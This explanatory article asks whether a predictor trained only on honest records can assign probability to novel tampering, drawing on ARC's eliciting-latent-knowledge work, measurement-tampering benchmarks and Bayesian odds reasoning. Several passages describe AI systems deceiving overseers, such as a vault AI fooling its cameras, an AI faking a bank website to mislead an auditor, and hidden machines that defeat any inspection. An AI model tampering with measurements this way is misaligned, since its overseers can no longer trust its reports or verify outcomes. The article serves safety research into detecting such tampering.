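# Can a predictor give probability to tampering its training data never showed?

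## What a predictor of records is, and how tampering enters

A predictor is a machine-learning model trained only to estimate how probable some records are, given others. A record is any observation that can be included in a dataset, such as a text, a photograph, a sensor reading or a line in a log. The large language models behind chatbots start out as predictors. In the first phase of their training, called pre-training, they assign probabilities to what comes next in a text. Models that forecast the next frame of a video do the same with images.

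People can also give a predictor hypothetical records. For example, a researcher might supply the first page of a paper announcing a cure for some disease and ask for the rest. Such a page might exist because somebody found the cure or because somebody faked the page. Faking it is a form of tampering, which means interfering with the process that produces records of the world so that a record is false. Can a predictor give tampering a non-negligible probability if its training data contained no example of it? This question comes from AI safety research, but statisticians and philosophers have long worried about the more general problem of assigning probabilities to kinds of events that nobody has yet seen.

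### What the training scores

During training, the predictor assigns probabilities to the possible next records, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the record that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty. *Shaking the foundations* (2021), a paper from DeepMind, states the standard result that the best strategy in expectation under this penalty is to hold a probability model of the whole sequence and condition it on the records so far, which gives P(next record | records so far). If hidden variables govern the sequence, this amounts to Bayesian prediction. The records so far shift probability among the possible values of the hidden variables, and the forecast follows from the updated probabilities.

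The penalty depends only on a probability and a record, not on the state of the world. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather station whose wind gauge has jammed and now always shows "no wind". A predictor of that station's reports gets its best score by forecasting "no wind", even in a gale. The paper uses the gauge to discuss a different system, one that answers questions about the weather and whose answers somebody checks against a second station. Once that system learns of the jam, it does best to ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements, or from how windy the place usually is.

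The second station helps, but it only supplies more records. Developers can only score a model against what they can observe, so they train it to predict the record. Nobody in the example measures sunshine, so no score can depend on it directly, even though sunshine affects the temperature reading and a capable model could estimate it. Such facts, which a predictor may represent internally but the record does not show, are called hidden states.

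A predictor of records can still need to track the world behind them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that forecasts what a software agent will observe next on a computer, given the history and the agent's latest action. In one case the agent runs a Python script that will crash with an out-of-memory error. The training target is the text of the error, but to predict it the model has to work through memory allocation and the dimensions of arrays.

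### The vault

The standard illustration of how tampering enters comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report of the Alignment Research Center. The report describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond. Its control system is built around a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. Human judges rate samples of predicted footage, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then evaluates many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage the second model rates highly.

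Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One may stop the thief, while another may end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a camera that no longer shows the room. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) retells the story with a thief who takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera. If the screen shows a good enough picture, the footage is the same as it would be with the diamond in place. The judges rate it the same, and a predictor that forecasts the footage correctly gets the same score either way.

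Christiano and colleagues think it is worth adding independent sensors, such as more cameras, possibly ones that watch one another, but they decline to rely on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool every sensor, and they think an owner who must keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is in a bad position. A second camera gives the predictor a second stream of records to forecast, and those records can also differ from what is in the vault.

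Christiano and colleagues then observe that a predictor that correctly forecasts footage of a diamond after elaborate tampering must somehow have represented the tampering, or it could not have got the footage right. They work this out for a predictor that reasons with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which variables are nodes and arrows mark which variables depend on which. The predictor fixes the nodes for the earlier footage and the actions, computes a joint probability distribution over all the other nodes, and reads off the later footage. If it forecasts a diamond on camera because a robber will interfere with the camera, that distribution must include the interference. They concede that any real model will be messier than this, and they leave open the problem of how to get such a model to report what it represents.

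That problem starts one step later than the one here, because it assumes that the model already represents the tampering. In the vault this assumption is reasonable, since the predictor receives the actions that cause the tampering. But if the predictor receives only footage of a diamond after a night when thieves were in the building, and is asked what happened, nothing in the input points to a screen. Any probability it gives to one has to come from what it had already learned.

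### Reasoning back from a record

In a simple account by Hubinger and colleagues, a good predictor would have to contain two parts. The first is a set of hidden states, such as where the diamond is, who is in the room, and whether somebody has cut a wire. The second is a model of the observation process, which is everything that turns those states into records. They call this process the "camera", even when there is no literal camera. The process draws on only some of the hidden states. For instance, the wall the camera hangs on never appears in the picture. A good predictor still needs some model of the wall and of much else out of shot, because anything in the world might later affect the camera.

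In symbols, write h for a complete state of the world, including the state of the camera and whatever stands in front of it, and r for a record. The probability of the record is

P(r) = Σₕ P(h) · P(r | h),

where P(h) is how probable the state was to begin with and P(r | h) is the observation process. Conditioning means asking the predictor what is likely given that a certain record exists, and it runs this relation backwards:

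P(h | r) = P(h) · P(r | h) / P(r).

A forecast of some further record r′ then averages over the states that could have produced the first one:

P(r′ | r) = Σₕ P(h | r) · P(r′ | h, r).

In one possible state of the vault, the diamond is in place and the camera's lens is clear. In another, the pedestal is empty and a screen shows the camera a convincing picture of the diamond. Both states make the footage almost certain, so seeing the footage doesn't change their relative probability.

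The equations describe what a predictor's answers should look like if it predicts well. Hubinger and colleagues do not claim that a trained network carries out these sums. The equations also show that conditioning can change the probability of events before the record. For example, news that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow is strong evidence that the treasure is there today. A predictor's explanation also depends on what else it has learned. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, the record has Hubinger moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him might infer that he wants to be near his family, while one that knows he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake, although the record does not mention one.

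A user can condition a predictor only on things it takes as input, such as a camera image of a diamond. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of condition an observation conditional. Whether the diamond is really there is a hidden state, and the predictor has no input for hidden states. If it represents them at all, it does so in an internal form that nobody has labelled. The most a user can do is supply many records that would be hard to explain unless the diamond were there, such as footage from other angles, a guard's log or a jeweller's certificate. Typing "there is a diamond in the vault" into a language model does not get round this limit, because the model then conditions only on that sentence appearing in a document.

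Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a way to build the missing input. They would rewrite most ordinary text as records of claims, in the form "source S asserted X", and keep a separate grammatical form for statements of fact. Whenever a source asserts X, training would have to include "X is true" among the hidden variables that might explain the assertion. A user could then ask about X itself. They specify what the rewriting step must achieve but do not yet supply an algorithm for it. They also say that the problem Christiano and colleagues posed is not fully resolved, because a model might hold beliefs that it never expresses in words. The scheme also admits verified measurements as facts, but someone has to verify them, and in the vault example the thief attacks the measurement itself.

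### When the records are text

According to Hubinger and colleagues, a language model has an observation process that plays the same role as a camera. People write about some of what happens in the world, and some of that writing reaches the internet, where software collects it. Developers filter the collection and split what remains into tokens, the short fragments of text that the model predicts. A prompt is then a condition on a record, and the model predicts what would follow if that text had appeared in the data.

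Hubinger and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5. When they gave it only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the same title as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, it produced a document that claimed to contain the solution. The new prompt made a document with that claim more likely, but as they point out, this does not show whether the text was the model's best attempt at a solution. The demonstration is weak evidence because it used one sample per prompt and a model that had been further trained on human feedback after pre-training. They are unsure whether such models still count as predictors.

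Text can give a false picture of the world even if nobody has tampered with it. Newspapers report plane crashes and ignore safe landings, so a model that accurately predicts newspaper text will greatly overstate how often planes crash. According to *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (2025), a language model's probabilities match those of events only if its training data consist solely of faithful reports, in the proportions in which the events occur. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) adds that many different states of the world can produce similar text. Fiction and jokes make text an even less reliable guide to the world. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a predictor shown the title page of a definitive textbook on AI alignment would take it for an April Fools' post. They suggest adding other records, such as a date, a web address, independent reviews and signed endorsements,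 but note that dates and addresses are also observations that somebody could fake.

Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that language models do not directly represent the world. On his view, they represent a class of appropriate linguistic production that their makers construct. Hubinger and colleagues respond to a related doubt, that a language model simulates only the author of a text. They argue that what people write depends heavily on their surroundings, so a very good predictor of writing would also need a model of those surroundings, probably more detailed near the author and less detailed further away. They treat this as a working assumption and list alternatives, including that a language model is a loose collection of rules of thumb. Even on Ruyant's view, much of the problem remains, because retractions and exposés are also text, and one can still ask how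 often a model would continue the announcement of a cure with the news that it was a fraud.

### The question and two short answers

Suppose every record in a predictor's training data was honest, and none showed or described a certain way of forging records. Someone then conditions the predictor on a record of an extremely good result. Does the predictor give any non-negligible probability to the record having been forged in that way?

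One short answer is no. If the records in training always matched the world, a model that rules out forgery makes the same forecasts on those data as a model that allows for it. Both receive the same penalty, so training doesn't favor the model that allows for forgery.

The other short answer is yes, if the predictor models people and devices well enough. Hubinger and colleagues argue this for a more extreme case, in which the forger is a hostile AI far more capable than any human. They hold that the training data need not contain any examples of such a system. The predictor's model of the world only has to allow that one could exist and might try to deceive. The vault case requires less. A predictor can work out the trick if it has learned that thieves want diamonds, that a camera records whatever light reaches its lens, and that a screen can give off the same light as a diamond.

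## What counts as tampering absent from the data, and as giving it probability

The two short answers conflict less than they appear to, because "absent from the training data" and "gives probability" each have several meanings. For example, one predictor's training data may include a hundred heist novels, while another's consists of footage from a single camera in a quiet room. Neither dataset contains a real clip of a thief fooling a camera with a screen, but the first has far more information relevant to predicting such tampering.

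### Grades of absence

A training set can lack the screen trick to different degrees:

- The trick is rare but present. Among a hundred million clips of security footage, three come from cameras that a thief had fooled with a screen, and a police report explains each one.
- It is present but undetected. A screen once fooled the camera in a jeweller's shop, nobody ever noticed, and the clip sits in the dataset as ordinary footage of a necklace.
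- Text or fiction describes it, but no record shows it. The dataset includes the script of a heist film, but no footage from a camera that somebody fooled.
- The data show it for other devices only. In several clips a thief opens a voice-controlled lock with a recording of the owner, but nothing in the data concerns fooling a camera.
- The kind is absent, but its ingredients are present. No record shows or describes anyone deceiving a sensor, though there are optics textbooks, advertisements for high-resolution screens, trials of art forgers and news reports about jewel thieves.
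- The kind and its ingredients are both absent. The dataset is ten years of footage from one camera in a quiet room, with no thieves, no screens and no text.

Tampering is novel if no training record shows or describes tampering of that kind. The screen trick is clearly novel if the data contain at most its ingredients. The voice lock is a borderline case because the data contain examples of "playing a sensor a copy of what it expects" but not of "fooling a camera". Every forgery is new if its kind is defined narrowly enough, down to the brand of screen, and none is new if the kind is "deception", so anyone who claims that a kind of tampering is absent has to say how broadly they define it.

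### Why nobody can certify a clean dataset

Undetected forgeries make it hard to check any claim that a dataset contains no tampering. Suppose a fraction f of the records are forgeries, and inspectors recognize a fraction d of those. The forgeries they find will be a fraction f × d of the records. If they find none, either f or d may be zero, and they can't tell which from the search. The inspectors could plant some forgeries to measure d, but that only measures it for forgeries they know how to make. They usually compare a record with other records, such as a second camera's footage or a stock count, so the forgeries they miss are the ones that agree with everything available.

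The problem goes away in a small artificial world. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, generated short Python programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault, represented by a list that initially contains a diamond. Each program then measures the vault's shine, its hardness and its description of its contents. In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and further changes to the code make the other two measurements the same as if the diamond were still there.

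Roger and colleagues wrote the possible actions by hand and sorted them into 29 easy templates, which never produce good measurements without a diamond, and 76 hard ones, which can. Programs built only from easy templates form a trusted set. In the untrusted set of 20,000 training programs, 40% had three good measurements and a diamond, and 10% had three good measurements but no diamond. So one in five programs with three good measurements had no diamond. The researchers could check this directly because the diamond is an item in a list.

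Real records come with no such list. Roger and colleagues suggest that developers might still get a trusted set early in an AI system's training, while it imitates human demonstrations and people understand what it is doing. That guarantee comes from following the actions, since inspecting the records alone could not provide it. It also covers only tampering by the AI itself, because an outsider could have fooled the same sensors. Elsewhere researchers just assume a clean set. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does so in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, where the starting point is a dataset in which every appearance of the diamond is real. (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge.)

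Nobody observed how most of the text and images on the internet were made, so when a predictor is trained on them, we can only assume that a particular kind of tampering is absent. Even researchers who filter a dataset can remove only the tampering that they or their software recognize.

Undetected forgeries also differ in what a predictor could learn from them. If every later record also fits the honest story, the predictor can learn nothing about the trick from those records. But if the jeweller later files a puzzling insurance claim and the dataset includes it, the data contain an unlabelled trace of the trick, and a good enough predictor might connect the claim to the trick.

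### A positive number for every text

In the weakest sense of the phrase, a language model gives probability to everything. Its last step computes a score zᵢ for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

An exponential is never zero, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero, except through rounding. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. "The auditor found a screen in front of the camera" therefore has a positive probability after any prompt, and so does the same sentence with its words shuffled.

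Training also discourages probabilities very close to zero, because the penalty grows without limit as the probability of the token that actually came next approaches zero. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, propose thinking of a language model as a mixture:

P_model = λ · P_true + (1 − λ) · Q,

where P_true is the real distribution of the next word, Q is close to uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is near 1. If λ is 0.8, a value they mention, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, then a token that could never really come next still gets about 0.2/50,000, or four in a million. They call the picture idealized. It does show how a small positive probability can be a hedge against anything at all, with no connection to forgery. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) identifies another source of inflated probabilities.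 A model whose internal vectors are small compared with its vocabulary cannot set every token's probability freely, so it overestimates some of them.

Many systems delete these small probabilities when they generate text. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p and sets the probability of the rest to zero. Hewitt and colleagues report that after the words "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so with p = 0.95 no other word can follow. Top-p sampling can remove a word with a probability of 3% in the same way, even if that word decides whether a story becomes one about forgery. A system may therefore never mention forgery even though the underlying model gives it a probability that most people would want to know about.

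### A credence about the hidden cause

A stronger sense of "gives probability" concerns the state of the world behind the record. Here, a predictor's credence, or degree of belief, is the probability its internal model assigns to a hidden state, written P(h | r) in the notation above. Researchers who study prediction call the full set of these probabilities, one for each hidden state, a belief state.

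A predictor can hold different credences about the cause in two situations where it gives the next record the same probabilities. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who joins partway through and sees "01" can be certain that the random digit comes next. One who sees "10" can't tell which of the two digits was the random one. Both observers should think the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the first can be certain that the digit after it will be 0, while the second should give 1 a probability of three quarters.

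Shai and colleagues then trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a process that emits two random digits and a third that depends on them. An ideal observer of this process moves among 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next digit. Using linear regression, the researchers found these belief states in the network's internal activity, spread over several layers. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched differences in next-digit forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions between belief states even when they gave the same next-digit forecast.

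Something similar happens in ordinary language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial processes. Thirty of the processes were designed for the study, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The researchers could read the correct belief states from the models' activity, with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When they overwrote the activity with a different belief state, the models' forecasts mostly changed to match it, while overwriting it with a random one had no such effect.

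This is good evidence that predictors can give probability to causes that no record names, but weaker evidence about tampering. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models predicted well, and the hidden states of those processes left traces throughout the 20,000 letters. They also caution that the models might represent some other feature from which belief states can also be read, and that they have not settled whether the extra information affects forecasts beyond the next token. Both groups knew the true process, so they could compute the right belief state and search for it, which nobody could do for a kind of tampering that nobody has thought of.

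A predictor can also forecast well without a separate credence for each cause. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state more broadly, as any summary of the past that is as useful for predicting the future as the whole past. Such a summary can merge two causes if they lead to the same future records. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that a standard next-token predictor can be correct although the vector it passes to its output layer is not a belief state, even in this broader sense. That doesn't rule out a belief state elsewhere in the network, and in the three-digit process Shai and colleagues found one only by combining layers.

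### A credence large enough to matter

A predictor's credence in forgery matters to its users only if it is large enough to change the forecasts. A credence of one in a trillion is positive, but users will never see its effects. When Hubinger and colleagues argue about a hostile AI absent from the data, the predictor starts with only "some non-zero credence" that such systems exist or will exist. That credence changes the forecasts noticeably only if a surprising enough record raises it a great deal.

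If the forgery is perfect, as with the screen in the vault, we can't tell from the record how much probability a predictor gives to tampering. In another example from ARC, a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames of video. A predictor that suspects the swap and one that does not can differ only in what they forecast next, such as what a jeweller writes after examining the stone.

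### The audit test

A researcher could test this with a bank statement that shows a young company with a profit of a billion dollars. She gives a language model the statement, followed by the title page of an independent auditor's report dated a year later, and lets the model write the findings. She does this 1,000 times, without top-p sampling, and counts the continuations in which the auditor finds that the statement is a forgery.

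Let c be the model's credence that the statement is a forgery. Let q be the probability, according to the model, that an audit reports a forgery when there is one, and e the probability that it reports one when there is none. Then

P(audit reports a forgery) = c · q + (1 − c) · e.

Suppose the count is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%, and e is 1%. Then c is about 3% if q is 60%, but about 22% if q is 10%. The same count is compatible with very different credences, depending on how good the model predicts auditors to be.

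The researcher can roughly estimate e by repeating the test with an unremarkable bank statement, and q by adding earlier text that makes the forgery obvious. She should also note the method of forgery in each continuation, because a continuation in which an auditor uncovers a familiar kind of fraud is not evidence that the predictor gives probability to a novel kind.

The closest precedent is another dataset by Roger and colleagues. They had GPT-4 write stories in which an AI plans how to reach a profit target, then asked it what an auditor would find by looking at the bank's website, calling the bank and analyzing the transactions. In a separate question, they asked whether the account would actually contain the money. In 13% of the 3,825 training examples, GPT-4 answered that all three checks would succeed but the money would be missing. In one such story, the AI builds a copy of the bank's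 website and sends the auditor a deceptive email with a link to it. These stories state the plan, so GPT-4 did not have to infer the tampering from a good result, as the audit test would require. But its answers show that a model can predict a clean audit and still answer that the result is false.

### What the count can miss

Some of the test's limits come from sampling. If the auditor finds no forgery in 1,000 continuations, the true probability of forgery could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a probability is far below one in n, the average of n samples is almost always zero, so it cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. Simple sampling is already impractical for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*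 (2026).

A standard remedy is importance sampling, which *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts to language models. The researcher samples from a different distribution, p*, in which the rare outcome is common, and weights each sample by p/p*, where p is its probability under the original model. In the audit test, the researcher could add a hint that the auditor was suspicious, collect the continuations, and weight each one by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with it. Dorman and colleagues tried their method on a small model that writes children's stories, to find out how often it produces text that is very hard to read. They say applying such methods to industry-standard models will take a wide collaboration of experts.

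Even an accurate estimate of a tiny probability would be hard to interpret. One in a million might be a real credence in forgery, or it might be the general hedge that Hewitt and colleagues describe. One way to check is to compare it with the probability of an absurd finding of similar length, such as that the bank statement is a trout. If the predictor gives forgery no more probability than that, the number is not evidence that it has any view about forgery.

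The model may also not treat the audit as a real document. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* raises this problem for a proposal to train a predictor on descriptions of sensors paired with their readings, then ask it about sensors that nobody has installed. If the predictor has good evidence that no such sensor exists, it might predict what follows when somebody types a false description into the dataset, which wouldn't help the person asking. The model could likewise treat an audit that nobody commissioned as false text that somebody typed in.

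Hubinger and colleagues describe a related worry about the good record. If the record is improbable enough, a predictor may give more probability to somebody having written it as a prompt than to the events having happened. It may then continue the record as the author of a longer prompt would. In that case, the researcher would in a sense have fabricated the record, and she would learn little from her count about tampering with bank statements.

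A high count also doesn't prove that the model has a credence about the cause. The model could have learned that articles about spectacular profits often come before articles about fraud, and continue the text on that basis, without representing the money in the account. This association would still change its forecasts, which may be all that a user cares about. But it is less likely to produce the details of a novel trick, which is another reason to note the method in each continuation.

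### Tiny machines

The audit is a record, so a forger can tamper with it too. In its list of counterexamples, ARC imagines an AI that has secretly built tiny machines that take apart the objects in a room and replace them with copies that look the same from outside. If somebody breaks an egg, the machines make the sound of a cracking shell and quickly produce a yolk. Almost any experiment would give the result it would have given in the original room.

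In the formula for the audit test, this means that q equals e. An audit is no more likely to report a forgery when there is one than when there is none, so the probability of such a report is e whatever the value of c. A model could be almost certain of the tiny machines and still correctly forecast a clean audit every time.

Further investigation may not help. ARC considers asking a second AI to design an experiment that would expose the deception, such as building an X-ray machine to show that the room is empty. The experiment fails if the first AI has also tampered with the instruments that record the result. The second AI might also stage tampering itself and present that as its discovery. If it could do so in any room, the discovery would not be evidence that the first AI had tampered in this one.

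ARC claims only that such failures are possible and does not estimate how likely they are. The test still has some power against less perfect forgers. If each audit had a 5% chance of exposing the forgery, and the chances were independent, 20 audits would have a 64% chance of exposing it. The researcher could ask the model for a long series of later records rather than just one report. But the chances are not independent if the forger looks for every new sensor and tampers with it. ARC considers such a forger a more realistic threat than the machines.

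A kind of tampering can also change its grade of absence quickly, as the tiny machines show. ARC's post describes them and is on the web, so any training set that includes the post contains a description of them, although no record shows them.

With forgers this good, we can only tell whether a predictor gives tampering any probability by looking inside it. ARC proposes to find an explanation of why the model predicts a diamond on camera in the clean dataset, and then to check whether the same explanation holds for a new case. Even a replica that matched the diamond atom for atom would fail this check, because the usual explanation is that a stable object stayed where it was. When ARC published the proposal, it did not have an adequate definition of "explanation".

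## How conditioning on a good result enlarges a small probability

Suppose a predictor gives a probability of one in a million to somebody forging a young company's bank statement by a method nobody has used before. Whether that is small enough to ignore depends on what the statement shows. A real profit of a billion dollars would also be very improbable, so if the statement shows one, the predictor has two improbable explanations for the same record. The probability of forgery given the statement depends on how the two compare. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as weighing improbabilities.

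### The odds formula

Let S be the event that the company really made the profit, and T the event that it did not and somebody used the new method of forgery. Let G be the record, in this case the bank statement. The rule for conditioning gives a probability for each explanation:

P(T | G) = P(T) · P(G | T) / P(G)

P(S | G) = P(S) · P(G | S) / P(G).

P(G) is hard to work out, because it covers every way the statement could have come about. Dividing one equation by the other removes it:

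P(T | G) / P(S | G) = [P(T) / P(S)] · [P(G | T) / P(G | S)].

The left side is the posterior odds, the ratio of the two probabilities after the predictor has taken the record into account. P(T)/P(S) is the prior odds, the same ratio beforehand. The last factor compares how probable this record is under each explanation. P(G | T) may be well below one, since a forger with a new method could have invented a smaller profit.

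To see how this works, take some invented numbers. A real profit of this size has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and it would produce such a statement with probability 0.9. A forger with the new method would produce this statement with probability 0.01. For comparison, take an ordinary statement from a company that had a 50% chance of making the modest profit it shows, and leave the other numbers alone. If tampering and real success are the only explanations, the results are:

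| Prior probability of tampering | Probability after the billion-dollar statement | Probability after the ordinary statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | about 1 in 9 million | about 1 in 45 trillion |
| 1 in a million | 10% | about 1 in 45 million |
| 9 in a million | 50% | about 1 in 5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92% | about 1 in 450,000 |

With a prior of one in a million, the billion-dollar statement makes tampering 100,000 times more probable than it was, though real success is still the better explanation. The two are equally probable when P(T) · P(G | T) = P(S) · P(G | S). Solving for P(T) gives the break-even prior:

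P(T) = 0.0000001 × 0.9 / 0.01 = 0.000009, or 9 in a million.

This number depends on the other inputs. If the forger were certain to produce exactly this statement, the break-even prior would fall to 9 in 100 million. The formula also starts from a prior, and doesn't show how a predictor could arrive at one for a method it has never seen.

All four priors are harmless when the statement is ordinary. Such a statement is evidence against tampering, because a company with a modest profit is much more likely to produce it than a forger is. Someone who checked the predictor's forecasts only on ordinary statements would struggle to tell a prior of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a trillion.

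### Miracles and mind-reading

David Hume made this comparison in the eighteenth century, when he argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. The physicist E. T. Jaynes applied similar reasoning to experiments on extrasensory perception in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012), a chapter of his posthumous textbook. He thought deception and many other explanations of the published results were more plausible than extrasensory perception, so more striking results only made him more confident of deception.

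Jaynes's argument includes luck as a third explanation, and a mildly good run of card guesses could easily be luck. As the run gets longer, luck becomes a worse explanation, and the probability it loses is divided between deception and extrasensory perception in the proportion given by the odds formula. If deception started out a thousand times more probable than extrasensory perception and both would produce the run equally often, deception gets almost all of it.

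Bank statements also have other explanations, such as a clerk's error or a user who typed the statement in as a prompt. Including them lowers the percentages in the table but does not change the odds of tampering relative to real success.

The odds of who or what produced a record can change even if the record stays the same. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players were most likely two exceptional humans, but by 2022 such a game was almost certainly played by a computer.

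### A prior of exactly zero

If P(T) is zero, the right side of the formula is zero whatever the record contains. Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, avoids this by reserving probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true. The name comes from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell asked the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley recommended leaving a little probability, perhaps one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese, because otherwise even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change your mind.

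Unlike a prior of zero, a prior of one in a trillion can grow with evidence. After the billion-dollar statement, a predictor with that prior gives tampering a probability of only about 1 in 9 million. Suppose three independent auditors then report a forgery, and each report is a thousand times more probable if there was a forgery than if there wasn't. Together the reports multiply the odds of tampering by a billion, which raises its probability to about 99%. A predictor with a prior of zero would have to explain the reports some other way, such as by supposing that all three auditors were incompetent.

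A language model gives every sentence a small positive probability, but this does not guarantee a positive prior for the forgery itself. If the model's internal picture of the world has no state in which a bank statement is false, further evidence could make the sentence "the auditor found a forgery" more probable while the probability of an actual forgery stays at zero.

### More records, with and without a forger behind them

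People who want a predictor to believe a surprising record often add more records that support it. The blog post *and one that, as John Earman has noted, has been around* (2011) quotes a review in which the philosopher Richard Swinburne describes Charles Babbage's calculation of how well this can work. Suppose a trillion people have died and none has returned to life. By a rule of Laplace's, the chance that the next one returns is then about one in a trillion. Babbage found that eleven independent witnesses who each tell the truth 99 times in 100 would be enough to make a resurrection probable.

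The odds formula shows why so few witnesses are needed. If each witness's report is 99 times more probable when the resurrection happened, seven witnesses multiply the odds by about 93 trillion, which outweighs the prior. But this depends on the witnesses being independent. Suppose there was one chance in a million that somebody had arranged for all of them to tell the same story. We would expect eleven matching reports from either the resurrection or the conspiracy, so the conspiracy remains about a million times more probable. Adding witnesses makes it less probable that they were all separately mistaken, but barely changes the odds between the resurrection and a conspiracy.

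Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, show that agreement among test results can lower confidence. They imagine a Roman pot dug up in Britain that is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. In both countries, 1% of pots come from makers who deliberately added the element, and those pots test positive 90% of the time. The probability that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five positive results in a row. After twenty it falls to about 62%, and further positives push it towards 50%. An ordinary British pot would have produced some negative results by then, so twenty positives in a row suggest that the maker added the element.

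Their calculation for police line-ups has the same structure. They assume that the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and that 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. Using error rates from an eyewitness experiment, they find that confidence in guilt starts to fall after three unanimous identifications and never reaches 95%. Their model leaves out the possibility that a line-up might be biased for some witnesses and fair for others.

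Suppose the user adds more records to the bank statement. Genuine records would each support the profit 90% of the time, while a forger who controls all the records would make every one support it. With a prior of one in a million, the probability of tampering was 10% after the statement alone. It would rise to about 48% after twenty more records that all support the profit. If the forger copied the usual rate of disagreement, the probability would stay at 10% however many records the user added.

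Gunn and colleagues also give an example from cryptography in which repetition stops helping. A common test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a number that isn't prime at most a quarter of the time, and software repeats the test to make errors rarer. The computer's memory can also fail in a way that makes the program accept everything. If p is the probability of that failure, the chance of wrongly accepting a number after k rounds is

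4⁻ᵏ · (1 − p) + p,

which never falls below p. They estimate p at about 2.6 in 10 trillion for a program that has been in memory for a month. After about 21 rounds the memory fault is the larger risk, and further rounds achieve very little.

Hubinger and colleagues find a similar limit for a predictor that gives some probability to a hostile, far more capable AI already existing. If such an AI could fake any record the user might supply, no choice of records could bring the probability of its involvement below its starting value. If the records are less probable than the AI itself, the AI becomes the leading explanation for them. Hubinger and colleagues add that the limit is lower if the AI might fail to produce the records.

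#### Records the forger cannot reach

A record helps if the forger would have trouble producing it. Suppose a competitor's accounts show that it lost thousands of customers to the young company. Accounts like these might have a probability of 0.9 if the profit is real, but only 0.05 if the statement is a forgery, since the forger can't alter them and they would support the forgery only by coincidence. Each record like this divides the odds of tampering by 18. Starting from the 92% in the last row of the table, one record lowers the probability of tampering to 38%, a second to about 3%, and a third to about 0.2%, provided that the records are independent.

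The predictor may be unsure which records the forger can reach. Suppose the prior of 1 in 10,000 includes one chance in a million of a forger who controls every record and imitates genuine ones perfectly. Three records like the competitor's accounts nearly rule out the weaker forgers but are no evidence against this one. The probability of tampering then falls from 92% to about 10%, and more such records would not lower it further. The calculation uses the predictor's belief about what the forger can reach, so a secure record does not lower the probability if the predictor believes it could have been faked.

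In a variation on the pot example, Gunn and colleagues suppose that the test still works on the contaminated pots, but less well. A run of positive results first lowers confidence that the pot is British, because it suggests contamination. With enough results, confidence rises again towards certainty, because even a weak test eventually shows whether the pot is British if it is repeated enough times. Likewise, many records that a forger only partly controls may still reveal the truth.

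#### Asking for less at once

Some extra records do not help check the others. If a user asks for a document that reports two breakthroughs, the second makes the whole story less probable, but a powerful forger can write it just as easily. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a post written under Hubinger's mentorship, analyzes this problem for a manipulative AI that can match any condition with a probability of about one. If the condition has a probability x without such an AI, conditioning on it multiplies the odds of manipulation by 1/x.

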